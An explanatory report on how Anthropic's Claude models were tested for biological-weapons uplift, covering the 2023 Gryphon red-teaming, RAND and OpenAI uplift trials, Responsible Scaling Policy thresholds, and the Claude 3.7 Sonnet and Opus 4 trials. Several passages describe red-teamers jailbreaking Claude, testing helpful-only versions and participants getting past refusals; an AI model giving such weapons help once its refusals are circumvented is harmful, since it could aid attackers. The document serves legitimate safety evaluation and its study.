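# Outside biosecurity red-teaming and uplift trials of Anthropic's Claude models

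## What are biosecurity red-teaming and uplift trials?

Biosecurity is the work of protecting people, animals and crops from dangerous organisms and toxins, whether these spread naturally or somebody releases them on purpose. Large language models can answer technical questions in biology, so the companies that build them have to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic tests its Claude models for this with automated question sets and with two methods in which people use the model, red-teaming and uplift trials.

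In red-teaming, experts try to get harmful output from a model and judge how useful it would be to an attacker. An uplift trial is a controlled experiment in which two groups attempt the same task, one with the model and the internet and the other with the internet only. Uplift is how much the model improves a person's performance on that task. Anthropic had outside specialists red-team Claude in 2023, and an uplift trial was later part of the evidence behind its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025.

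### Expert judgement and measured difference

In red-teaming, an expert questions the model in conversation and, when an answer is nearly right, presses on the weak part to see whether the model can fix it. The expert can notice a danger that nobody thought to write a test question about, and can say which stages of a weapons project the model helps with and which it gets wrong. Anthropic publishes a report called a system card with a model, describing its tests and their results. According to the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the experts had no pass mark to apply, and wrote a report on whether releasing the model without the stricter safeguards would meaningfully raise the risk. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, the experts also gave grades. The scale in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) runs from 0 (nothing useful beyond a textbook or a simple web search) through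 2 (specific information that saves an expert meaningful time) to 4 (rare insight of the kind a world-leading specialist might offer).

Experts are poor stand-ins for beginners, though. They can spot and avoid a wrong answer that a beginner might waste time following, and they may be unimpressed by advice that a beginner would find decisive. They can also misjudge the model outside their own speciality. Several of the Mythos Preview red-teamers concluded that the model helps most in subjects the user knows least about, but one cautioned that people may simply find it hard to recognise errors in an unfamiliar subject.

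An uplift trial avoids this problem by having the less expert people do the work and comparing what they produce. This measures a difference between groups, which expert opinion cannot do. The result applies only to one task, one type of participant and one period of time, and the number alone does not show which part of the model's help mattered. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, that no single uplift study can answer every question about a threat.

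### An invented trial

Suppose a university wants to know whether a model helps beginners plan how to get corals to spawn in a laboratory tank, a hard but harmless project. It recruits twenty students who have never kept an aquarium and gives them two days to write a complete plan. Ten of them, the control group, may use the internet. The other ten may also use the model.

Marine biologists then mark the plans without knowing which group wrote which. They use a rubric, a scoring guide that allots points for water chemistry, feeding, lighting, equipment, the timetable and the care of the larvae. If the control group averages 30 points out of 100 and the assisted group averages 60, the uplift is 2×, or 30 points. A rise from 10 to 40 is also 30 points, but the ratio is 4×. Without the control group, the 60 would mean little, because the students might have reached 55 with a search engine.

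A plan could also score 85 and still contain a critical failure, an error that would by itself probably make the plan fail in the real world. For example, corals take their cue to spawn from the seasons and the moon, so a plan that keeps the water at one temperature all year and the nights uniformly dark will probably produce no spawning, however good the rest of it is. Graders therefore count critical failures separately from points. In one of the Mythos Preview trials, the rubric had 96 points and listed 18 possible critical failures.

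Suppose the model is trained to decline questions about collecting corals, because the law protects many wild ones. The assisted students would do worse, and the trial would partly measure the model's refusals. Testers avoid this by using a helpful-only model, a version without its trained refusals. This matters in weapons testing, where Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) tells testers to assume that attackers may get around a model's refusals with cleverly built prompts, or may steal the model. Scores from a helpful-only model therefore measure what the model can do, and an ordinary customer should get much less help from the finished product.

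### The jobs in a test

In any test, somebody has to define the threat, design the task, recruit the participants, grade their work, set the threshold, interpret the result and publish it. One organisation can do all these jobs or several can divide them, and much of the argument over a test's independence is about who did which.

Defining the threat requires choosing an attacker, a goal and a point of comparison. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic considered attackers with roughly an undergraduate science degree. It focused on the biological risks with the largest consequences, such as pandemics, and measured success against what people could have done with the tools of 2023. That baseline is now hard to reproduce in a control group, because search engines put AI-written answers at the top of the page. Participants limited to the internet will therefore still have access to AI unless the organisers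 block some sites.

Participants cannot be allowed to carry out a real attack, so organisers have to set a task that stands in for one. They can set laboratory work with a harmless substitute, which tests hands-on skill, but the substitute may not behave like the real thing and the work is slow and expensive. Or they can ask for a written plan, which is safe and can cover a whole project. However, many practitioners whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed thought paper exercises were a highly dubious proxy for a real attack.

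Organisers cannot recruit terrorists, so they choose people with similar education, laboratory experience and familiarity with AI, and have to guess which of these matters most. Company employees are convenient but probably too sophisticated. Participants who know one another may help each other, and members of the control group can use a chatbot at home. Pay also matters, because contractors may otherwise be much less motivated than the imagined attacker.

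Under the proposed standard, developers would state who graded the work, whether the graders knew which condition each piece came from, and how closely they agreed. They would also state when they chose their threshold, since a developer who has already seen the scores can pick a convenient one. For the Mythos Preview red-teaming, Anthropic counted a median grade of 2 as a meaningful signal that the model could help with known weapons. For new kinds of weapons, it looked for a grade of 4 from at least a third of the experts and no fewer than three.

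Interpretation means judging how much risk a test score implies, and it is the least settled of the seven steps. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it was not sure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. Anthropic's own staff interpreted the results. One team wrote up the evidence, another criticised the write-up, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's risk policy, made the decision.

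Publishing the details that would let a reader check a test may also help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement.

### The policy behind the thresholds

The thresholds that matter most for Claude come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which is voluntary and links what a model can do to the safeguards it needs. Anthropic published it in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. Version 2.2 was in force when Claude Opus 4 came out.

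That version is based on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which a model requires stronger protections. Anthropic groups these protections into AI Safety Level (ASL) Standards. Under ASL-2, the baseline, Anthropic trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and protects its weights, the numbers that make up the model, from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 protections must withstand persistent attempts at misuse and sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. For ASL-3, Anthropic added classifiers, separate programs that monitor conversations in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related content.

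The threshold that triggers ASL-3 for weapons is CBRN-3 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). A model reaches it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. A higher threshold, CBRN-4, concerns substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes.

The policy requires Anthropic to show that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold. If it cannot, it must act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that, for a substantial period, it may be unable to show either that a model is close to a threshold or that it is sufficiently far below it. Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 on this basis, without finding that the model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold.

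Most of Anthropic's tests in this period were rule-out evaluations, which are meant to show that a model is below a threshold. A model that cannot answer the questions presumably cannot guide a project that depends on the answers, but a good score is ambiguous because such a project takes more than knowing the answers. A rule-in evaluation is meant to show that a model has reached the threshold, so it needs a harder and more realistic task. Some tests have a separate cutoff for each purpose. On one group of automated planning tasks in 2025, a score below 50% ruled a model out, a score above 80% ruled it in, and a score in between meant more testing was needed. Anthropic describes uplift trials as the typical rule-in method, but it used the Claude Opus 4 trial for a rule-out decision because a good plan on paper is only weak evidence that someone could carry it out.

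In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the original version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not unconditionally commit Anthropic to following those recommendations on its own. It also replaces the CBRN thresholds with two that cover only chemical and biological weapons.

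CB-1 concerns known weapons. Like CBRN-3, it assumes an attacker with a basic technical background, but it adds that the weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card defined it as the ability to significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to create or obtain and deploy weapons whose potential damages go "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19".

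Anthropic acknowledged in the same system card that, on a very literal reading of the CB-2 threshold, many models already gave such teams "significant help" simply by making them more productive. It revised the threshold in May 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires that a model be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" whose lack now limits the development of novel weapons, so that a well-funded team could do without one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. This demands more of the model, but the threshold for harm was lowered from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable or worse. CB-2 findings from April 2026 and from later that year therefore answer somewhat different questions.

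The rewrite also changed how Anthropic uses test results. System cards now put less weight on ruling in and ruling out, and the results contribute to a broader judgement in a Risk Report, which Anthropic has committed to publishing, with redactions, every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first, covers the company's models together and assesses their safeguards as well as their abilities. Where Anthropic believes its safeguards are already sufficient, it may say less about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

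### Why a developer goes outside

Few people know enough about biological weapons to judge a model's advice on them, and most of them work in government, defence research or specialist firms. For chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic said in 2025 that it relied on partners for the assessments. Even with outside help, few experts take part. Over a dozen red-teamed Mythos Preview on biology and two on chemistry. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent reading of the public evidence on a later model, objects that some expert evaluations may have involved fewer than ten people, with only three on chemical weapons.

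Some of the knowledge is also secret. Since February 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, has tested Claude models for nuclear and radiological risk. It gives only high-level metrics and guidance to Anthropic, which has to act on the results without seeing the details.

Credibility is also a concern, because a developer that tests its own product has a commercial interest in the result. McCaslin and colleagues point to Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests and to Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Hiring an outside firm only partly addresses this, because the developer still pays the firm. Anthropic accepts this concern for reviewers of its Risk Reports, who must have no financial interest in the company and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies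 for revenue. These conditions do not cover the firms that red-team the models or grade the trials.

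## What did outside experts find when they tested Claude in 2023?

Anthropic's first biosecurity project ran throughout the first half of 2023, before the company had a Responsible Scaling Policy or thresholds to test against. Outside specialists red-teamed Claude and found that it could sometimes answer questions about biological weapons at an expert's level, although it often made mistakes. Anthropic announced the findings in July 2023 and warned that the biosecurity risk could become real within two to three years.

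Most of what is public about the project comes from two accounts. The first is Anthropic's blog post *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), which credits "top biosecurity experts" and names no firm. In November, Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) reported that Anthropic had hired Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy that Deloitte later absorbed. The second account is a *Written Statement* (2023) that Gryphon's executive chair, Rocco Casagrande, gave to a Senate forum on AI three weeks after the Semafor report. Casagrande is a biochemist and, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), a former United Nations weapons inspector.

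| | Anthropic, July 2023 | Casagrande, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | Unnamed experts | Gryphon staff with advanced degrees in virology or microbiology |
| Time | Six months, more than 150 hours | Work with AI developers since February; no hours given |
| Access to the model | Secure interface without the public product's monitoring and enforcement | Not described |
| Questions | Not described | Several dozen, each asked at least ten times |
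| Evidence of a trend | Larger models did better | Simulated earlier versions did worse |
| Safeguards | Changes to training, and classifiers | Workshops to list the misuse that training should prevent |
| When the risk becomes serious | Two to three years | Possibly the next year |

Casagrande described work for several developers and wrote mostly about "frontier LLMs" (large language models) in general, so some of the findings may not be about Claude. Neither account includes a score.

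### How the experts tested the model

Anthropic and the experts first decided which information would be dangerous, how someone would have to combine it to cause harm, and how accurate and frequent Claude's answers would have to be. By this standard, a single alarming answer means little, because causing harm often takes many accurate pieces of information.

Gryphon's rubric was a list of questions about critical gaps in knowledge at every stage of a weapons project. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a single answer does not show whether the model has the knowledge or whether a user could rely on it. Asking ten times gives a rough idea of how often it is right. Casagrande reported that the models often made mistakes or invented things, but answered almost every question accurately at least sometimes and a few critical ones nearly always.

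That difference matters a great deal to a beginner. Suppose a project depends on ten answers, the model gets each one right 80% of the time, and the user cannot spot the errors. The chance that all ten are right is 0.8^10, or about 11%. At 95% accuracy, the chance is about 60%. A modest improvement in reliability could therefore make a large difference to a long project.

The experts worked without the tools that monitor the public version of Claude, but they still had to learn to jailbreak it, or get it to answer despite its safety training. So the model they tested was probably not a helpful-only model. The testing was also short, since 150 hours is less than four weeks' work for one person at 40 hours a week.

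### What they found

Anthropic reported that Claude could sometimes produce sophisticated, accurate and detailed knowledge at an expert level. This was infrequent in most of the areas studied but frequent in some. Casagrande wrote that the models gave useful and accurate information at every stage, and that they could help experienced scientists with subjects their education had not covered and people with less training with the science itself. One Gryphon tester, who had done postdoctoral research on a dangerous virus, found that the models could solve common laboratory problems with that virus at a postdoctoral level.

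Casagrande also described a test of whether the models were improving. Gryphon and the developers took versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier and asked them more than a dozen questions 10,000 times. The simulated earlier versions did significantly worse. It is unclear whether each question was asked 10,000 times or whether that was the total for all of them. The margin of error on a question's success rate would be about one percentage point in the first case and three or four points in the second, compared with about 30 points for ten repeats.

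This is the best evidence in either account for expecting trouble soon, but it is limited. It shows that the models improved over about a year on questions Gryphon chose. It cannot show how long the improvement would continue, or whether better answers would let anyone complete a project. Casagrande nevertheless thought the timing of the study was unusual, because a year earlier the firm would probably have concluded that the risk was low, and a year later models that could truly help an attacker might already be available.

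In response to the findings, Anthropic changed Claude's training so that the model could better distinguish harmful from harmless biology, and added classifiers to make it harder to collect many expert-level answers in sequence. It then hired Gryphon again to work out what else Claude should refuse to help with. Gryphon held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts, who identified types of misuse beyond conventional biological weapons, including damage to ecosystems and to the biotechnology economy.

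### The forecast in the Senate

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presented the findings to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023, the day before the blog post appeared. The *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei* (2023) argued that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks, and that models at the time could supply some of it, "but incompletely and unreliably". It added that a "straightforward extrapolation" to the models expected in two to three years suggested a substantial risk that they would supply all the missing pieces, unless developers put safeguards in place.

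The forecast therefore had a condition, a range of dates and a non-numerical probability. Some of these details had already been lost by the time the hearing opened. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), the chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had read all three witnesses' written testimony, remarks that several of them had put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and that it might be less.

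Amodei wanted Congress to require safety tests before a company could release a powerful model, with biology among the top priorities. In his testimony, he described the Gryphon work only "at a very coarse level of detail", so anyone who had not been briefed privately had to take the findings on trust. He offered senators private briefings and said that officials already briefed had found the results disquieting.

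### Would a search engine do as well?

Anthropic thought that Claude without safeguards could speed up an attacker's work compared with using the internet alone, but the red-teaming had not measured this. Anthropic listed a comparison with a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run. Casagrande said the red-teaming could not show whether a model was a better source than a search engine or even a library.

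RAND, a US research organisation, made the comparison with Gryphon's help in the summer of 2023. Mouton, Lucas and Guest published the results in January 2024 in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. RAND called this a red-team study, but it had a control group and was really a small uplift trial.

Twelve teams of three people planned attacks on paper, with three teams assigned to each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a model that RAND called LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. RAND did not name the models, so it is not known whether Claude was one of them. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person. Most included somebody with relevant biology experience and somebody who knew language models.

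Four biology experts then graded the plans for biological feasibility, and four security experts graded them for operational feasibility, both on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND multiplied the two average scores and took the square root to get a viability score. This method penalises uneven plans, since an attack needs both parts to work. For example, scores of 3 and 3 give a viability of 3, while 5 and 1 give only 2.2.

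| Average score | Internet only | With a model | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viability | 3.52 | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |
| Biological feasibility | 4.13 | 3.38 | −0.75 | 0.37 |
| Operational feasibility | 3.06 | 3.38 | +0.31 | 0.41 |
| Operational feasibility, LLM A only | 3.06 | 3.94 | +0.88 | 0.14 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and none of these comes close. No plan was sound enough to base an attack on. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the abilities of the models available in summer 2023.

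That conclusion is too strong for the data. Only four plans came from teams without a model. RAND estimated that it could detect a difference in viability of about 1 point, and that it would have needed ten times as many teams to detect one of 0.22. It could easily have missed a real benefit of half a point. RAND is more careful elsewhere in the report, where it acknowledges that its results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

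The models RAND tested also kept their safeguards, unlike helpful-only models. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the internet. LLM B was more willing to answer, but its users lost time checking facts and getting past refusals.

Differences between the people may have hidden any effect of the models. RAND added three more teams, all with a model. Two had little experience of biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last among the 15. The third team, made up of experienced language model users, had the best plan, at 5.24. RAND attributed this to careful reading of scientific papers, with little help from the model. However, fewer experts graded that plan, and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

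### Two versions of the RAND result

Seven weeks before RAND published the study, Casagrande told the Senate forum that the teams with a model had planned the operational side of an attack "significantly better", but that the scientific side showed no significant difference. RAND, however, reported no significant difference in either.

In both accounts, teams with a model did somewhat better on operations. With LLM A, the gap was almost a full point. Casagrande called the finding preliminary because there were so few teams, and may have been working from scores that later changed or from the result for LLM A alone. Casagrande may also have meant "significantly" in its everyday sense. The three extra teams do not explain the conflict, because adding them to the published scores reduces the operational advantage to about 0.2 points. RAND's figures are the ones to use because they come with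 the scores and statistical tests, and they support a less worrying conclusion than the one the Senate forum heard.

Casagrande and RAND also explained the weak biology results differently. Casagrande suspected that the models made too many errors for a long scientific project, or that the participants did not know how to use them well. RAND's chat logs suggest that refusals also contributed. All three obstacles could shrink as models improve, users gain experience and attackers find ways around safeguards.

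Gryphon helped design the study and supplied 18 of the 45 people who wrote plans and two of the eight graders. RAND paid for the work from donations and its own income.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a second attempt at the comparison, again with Gryphon. Fifty biology experts and 50 students worked alone for up to five hours. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the experts' version did not refuse dangerous questions. Gryphon wrote the tasks, and its grader did not know who had used the model. Accuracy was higher with GPT-4 than without it, by 0.88 points out of 10 among the experts and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

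Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned against treating either trial as conclusive. The same differences could have been statistically significant with more participants, and critics had pointed out that OpenAI's result would have been significant without a correction that set a stricter threshold. Walsh also objected that RAND had not named its models, which made it hard to apply the result to others. Both trials tested only whether people could find information or write a plan.

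### Criticism of the evidence

Some biosecurity researchers doubted that information was the main obstacle. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who had interviewed scientists from the former US and Soviet weapons programmes, told Semafor that each stage of such work needs different, highly trained specialists. Much of their knowledge is tacit, learned by working in a laboratory and hard to write down. Casagrande answered in the same article that the models were developing extremely fast and already knew more science than expected, which does not really address the objection. The finding about laboratory troubleshooting is a better reply, since people usually learn that skill through experience, but Gryphon tested it in conversation and not at a bench.

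In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn raised a different complaint about the secrecy, after checking the biological evidence cited in a policy paper on the risks of open-source AI. 1a3orn found that the best evidence was Anthropic's own statements, which depended on the company's interpretation of data that nobody outside it could see.

Some readers of *Propaganda or Science* pointed out that the policy paper was about future models, so the weakness of current ones did not refute it. An employee of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, argued that researchers in this field often have evidence that would be dangerous to publish, but admitted that someone misled by secret evidence is still wrong. 1a3orn agreed that this was a real difficulty, but thought that an organisation seeking new laws based on secret information had to meet a higher standard than others.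 1a3orn thought it should say in advance what would count against its view, and pay trusted critics to work with it.

The SecureBio employee's point justifies withholding only the questions and answers. In a statement a few weeks later, Casagrande described the number of questions, the repeats and the comparison with earlier versions without giving an attacker anything useful. Anthropic could have published the same details in July. Success rates for each broad area would probably have been safe to publish too. Anthropic published more figures with later models, but the 2023 findings are still supported only by statements from the company and its contractor.

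### The forecast, three years later

The two-to-three-year mark fell between July 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic had already applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution in May 2025. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that Claude went from below expert level to well above it on a virology troubleshooting test within a year. It also presents the company's newer uplift trials as an important update to RAND's finding of no difference.

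RAND has since published a much more worried view. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) questioned three models from 2024, including a version of Claude, and concluded that the models could already guide a motivated user towards a weapon. However, their evidence, like Gryphon's in 2023, comes from conversations with the models, and such conversations cannot show how much further the user would get than with a search engine. In August 2026, RAND published a report on nine ways to reduce the risk, which Axios summarised in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

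Other statements from Anthropic suggest that the strongest version of the forecast had not come true by early 2026. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, from that January, still names biology as the greatest worry, but it says that making a biological weapon takes enormous expertise and that AI could remove that barrier in future. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, from September 2026, reported the company's view that its models from the previous year could not yet meaningfully assist dangerous biological research. Its current models were more capable, and it had tightened their safeguards.

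On that evidence, Anthropic was roughly right about when it would have to take the risk seriously, and Casagrande's suggestion of a single year was probably too early. It is much less clear whether models can now supply "all the missing pieces". The lack of any known AI-assisted attack doesn't settle that question, because the forecast was about models without safeguards and Anthropic has added them. Most of the evidence that the forecast came true also comes from Anthropic, which made the forecast.

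## How were the trials behind the Claude Opus 4 decision run, and what did they find?

By early 2025, Anthropic was comparing people who planned with Claude to people who had only the internet, a comparison its 2023 red-teaming had lacked. In the trial that informed the Claude Opus 4 decision, the internet group scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, though every participant's plan contained critical failures. Based on this and other evidence, Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, and it has not publicly settled the question since.

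### The Claude 3.7 Sonnet trials

Anthropic had already tried the design on the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it released in February 2025. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes two controlled trials, one with Anthropic employees and one with people from Sepal AI, a company that supplies specialists to AI developers. Participants had 12 hours over two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude. Everyone could use any software but received no coaching in how to use it. Deloitte, the consultancy that had absorbed Gryphon Scientific, graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

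| Participants | Internet only | With Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal AI | 24% ± 9% | 50% ± 21% | about 2.1× |
| Anthropic employees | 27% ± 9% | 57% ± 20% | about 2.1× |

The employees scored slightly higher than the Sepal participants both with and without the model, so the ratio of assisted to unassisted scores was almost the same in both groups. Scores varied much more among people who had Claude than among those without it. Some participants evidently benefited far more from the model than others, and one employee scored 91%.

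Before seeing the results, Anthropic recorded that an average score of 80% in the assisted group would indicate ASL-3 capabilities. Scores below 50% would suggest that several key steps were wrong. Both assisted groups averaged between 50% and 80%, closer to 50%. The employee who scored 91% was above the ASL-3 threshold, but the threshold applied to the group's average. No participant in either trial produced a convincing plan without critical failures.

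It is not entirely clear which models the participants used. According to the system card, the assisted group had Claude 3.7 Sonnet "with safeguards removed". A month later, Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) said that the Sepal participants had used two preview versions, and described only one of them as helpful-only. The employees had used either a different preview or the public version of the previous model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If some of these versions still refused questions, the scores understate what the model could do. Anthropic did not repeat the trials on the version it released, but checked that this version's scores on automated tests were in line with the earlier version's.

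The other evidence was also mixed. Deloitte's experts questioned the model for three days and found it sometimes more accurate than its predecessor, but still prone to errors that would have prevented real-world success. The model scored 69.7% on a long, 13-part automated virology task, which was too high to rule out ASL-3 but too low to confirm that it applied.

Anthropic had also run a small laboratory trial in 2024, which it described the following year. Eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. There was no sign of uplift, but everybody did surprisingly well, which left the model little room to help. Anthropic took this as a hint that hands-on skill may be less of an obstacle than many people think, though the trial was too small and the procedures too simple to show much more than that.

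The results were complicated enough that the two Anthropic teams that write up and critique the evidence went through several rounds of feedback. Anthropic concluded that the model was still sufficiently far from the CBRN-3 threshold and released it under ASL-2. It also warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3.

### What 2.8× and 5× mean

The February system card also introduced two thresholds for uplift. Anthropic's threat analysis suggested that uplift of 5× or more in a real-world trial would create significant additional risk, and that uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk at an acceptable level. Anthropic did not classify results in between. It used the same thresholds for Claude Opus 4 in May.

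Neither system card shows how Anthropic arrived at these numbers. Anthropic says it pre-registered the 80% mark but does not say when it chose the two ratios.

The ratios are easiest to understand as changes in an attacker's chance of success. If 2 in every 100 determined groups would succeed without AI, uplift of 2.8× would raise that to between 5 and 6, and uplift of 5× would raise it to 10. The trials, however, measured scores on a rubric, which can't exceed 100%. In the Opus 4 trial the control group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone with the model would have produced uplift of only 4×, short of the 5× threshold. Reaching the 2.8× threshold would have required an average of 70%.

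In May, Anthropic gave "raw uplift ≥ 0.8" as an alternative to the 5× threshold. If this means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible to meet, because with a control group at 25%, the assisted group would have had to score 105%. It more likely means an average score of 80%, the mark Anthropic had pre-registered for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Anthropic described its use of real-world ratios in a written test as conservative, apparently because a model helps more on paper than in practice, so one below 2.8× on paper would be further below it in reality. This is reasonable, but the 100% ceiling holds down the ratio in a written test, which makes the approach less conservative.

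### The Claude Opus 4 trial

For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic recruited outside participants through Sepal AI and Mercor, another company that finds skilled contractors for AI developers. It reported no employee group this time. Each group had 8 to 10 people, and Anthropic gave scores for three groups, which would make 24 to 30 people in all. One was a control group, one used Claude Sonnet 4 (the smaller of the two new models), and one used Claude Opus 4.

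The participants had up to two days to draft a comprehensive acquisition plan. As before, the control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude without its safeguards. Those groups used Claude through Claude.ai, Anthropic's ordinary chat website, where they could turn on a research tool and extended thinking, which lets the model reason for longer before it answers. They received no hints about which tools to use or how. Deloitte again graded the plans, with a rubric that covered the key steps in acquiring a weapon.

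| Group | Average score | Gain over control | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 17 points | 1.70× |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 38 points | 2.53× |

These scores are not comparable with February's because Deloitte had updated its rubric. Under the new version, the uplift from Claude 3.7 Sonnet was only 1.53×. The uplift from Sonnet 4 was slightly higher, and the uplift from Opus 4 was much higher.

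Every participant, including those with Opus 4, made critical errors that would have caused their plan to fail. Anthropic added in September 2025 that plans written with the Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, had substantially fewer of these errors than the control group's plans. So the model reduced critical errors as well as adding points to the plans' scores.

A weakness of the Sonnet 4 result is that participants used a snapshot saved partway through the model's development, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released version. Anthropic called the results initial and planned further testing, though it did not expect this to change its decision about the model. Nine months later, in its first Risk Report, Anthropic still gave 1.70× as Sonnet 4's uplift.

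Opus 4 scored 2.53×, below the 2.8× threshold, so the risk was acceptable by the wording of that threshold alone. Anthropic nevertheless judged the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". Its policy required a clear margin of safety, and Opus 4 would have reached the threshold if its group had averaged 70%, 7 points higher, or exceeded it if the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%. The groups had ten people or fewer, so Anthropic could hardly rely on such a small margin.

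Trials like this were rare. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers, listed the Opus 4 trial for Anthropic and none for the other six. However, OpenAI, one of the six, had run its GPT-4 trial with Gryphon the year before, so a developer with no trial listed may still have run one.

### What the other tests found

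Deloitte staff with extensive biosecurity experience also red-teamed both Claude 4 models over three days. They tested helpful-only and standard versions, looking for the points where an attacker would get stuck. They noted that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon. They judged that Sonnet 4 had improved in places, but not enough to increase harm, and placed it close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly below Opus 4.

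Both models still made critical errors. In February, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's errors "would have prevented real-world success". In May, Anthropic wrote that the new models' errors would have prevented it "for many actors". The May wording means that some attackers might be able to spot an error and get past it. Anthropic does not say who they might be or how many there are, and the system card does not include the detailed report by Deloitte's experts.

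Other outside testers also noticed a change. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its account of the new safeguards, states that some red-teaming partners found that Opus 4 "performed qualitatively differently from any model they previously tested". The system card has nearly the same sentence, with "several" in place of "some". Neither document names the partners or explains what was different. The remark is striking from professional testers, but hard to give much weight without those details.

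The automated tests gave no single answer.

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out ASL-3; above 80% rules it in | 55% | 83% |
| Long-form virology task 2 | The same | 63.5% | 72% |
| Weapons knowledge questions | At least expert level on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
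| Four sets of laboratory-skills questions | Human level on all four | Approaching it on three | At or above it on three |

Anthropic developed the long-form virology tasks with Deloitte, SecureBio and Signature Science. The model works as an agent, using software tools and carrying out a series of steps without a person guiding it. It has to design a workflow and write laboratory protocols, and it succeeds only if it gets every part right.

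Opus 4 scored 83% on the first task, above the 80% that was supposed to rule a model in. Anthropic did not treat this as proof that the model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, and wrote only that the results on the two tasks increased its level of concern. One reason for caution about the 83% is that it is a "max of 5" score, apparently the best of five attempts, and an attacker with little training might not know which of the five answers was the good one. Anthropic made the same argument for preferring the average on a different set of biology questions, where Opus 4 averaged 45% but reached 81% counting the best of 30 answers to each question. Another reason is that nearly all the improvement on the virology tasks came from one of their two components.

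The finished, safety-trained models scored higher on the first task than the helpful-only versions, so relying on the helpful-only versions would have given too low a figure. Anthropic guarded against this by testing many snapshots of each model and giving its decision-makers the highest score.

Sonnet 4's virology scores were not enough to justify Anthropic's decision to keep the model under ASL-2. Both were above the 50% rule-out threshold, in the middle range where Anthropic's own rule called for more evaluation. Anthropic correctly noted that Sonnet 4 was below the rule-in threshold, but that did not remove the need for more evaluation. The case for ASL-2 therefore depended heavily on Deloitte's red-teaming and on the uplift trial, whose participants had used an earlier and probably weaker version of the model.

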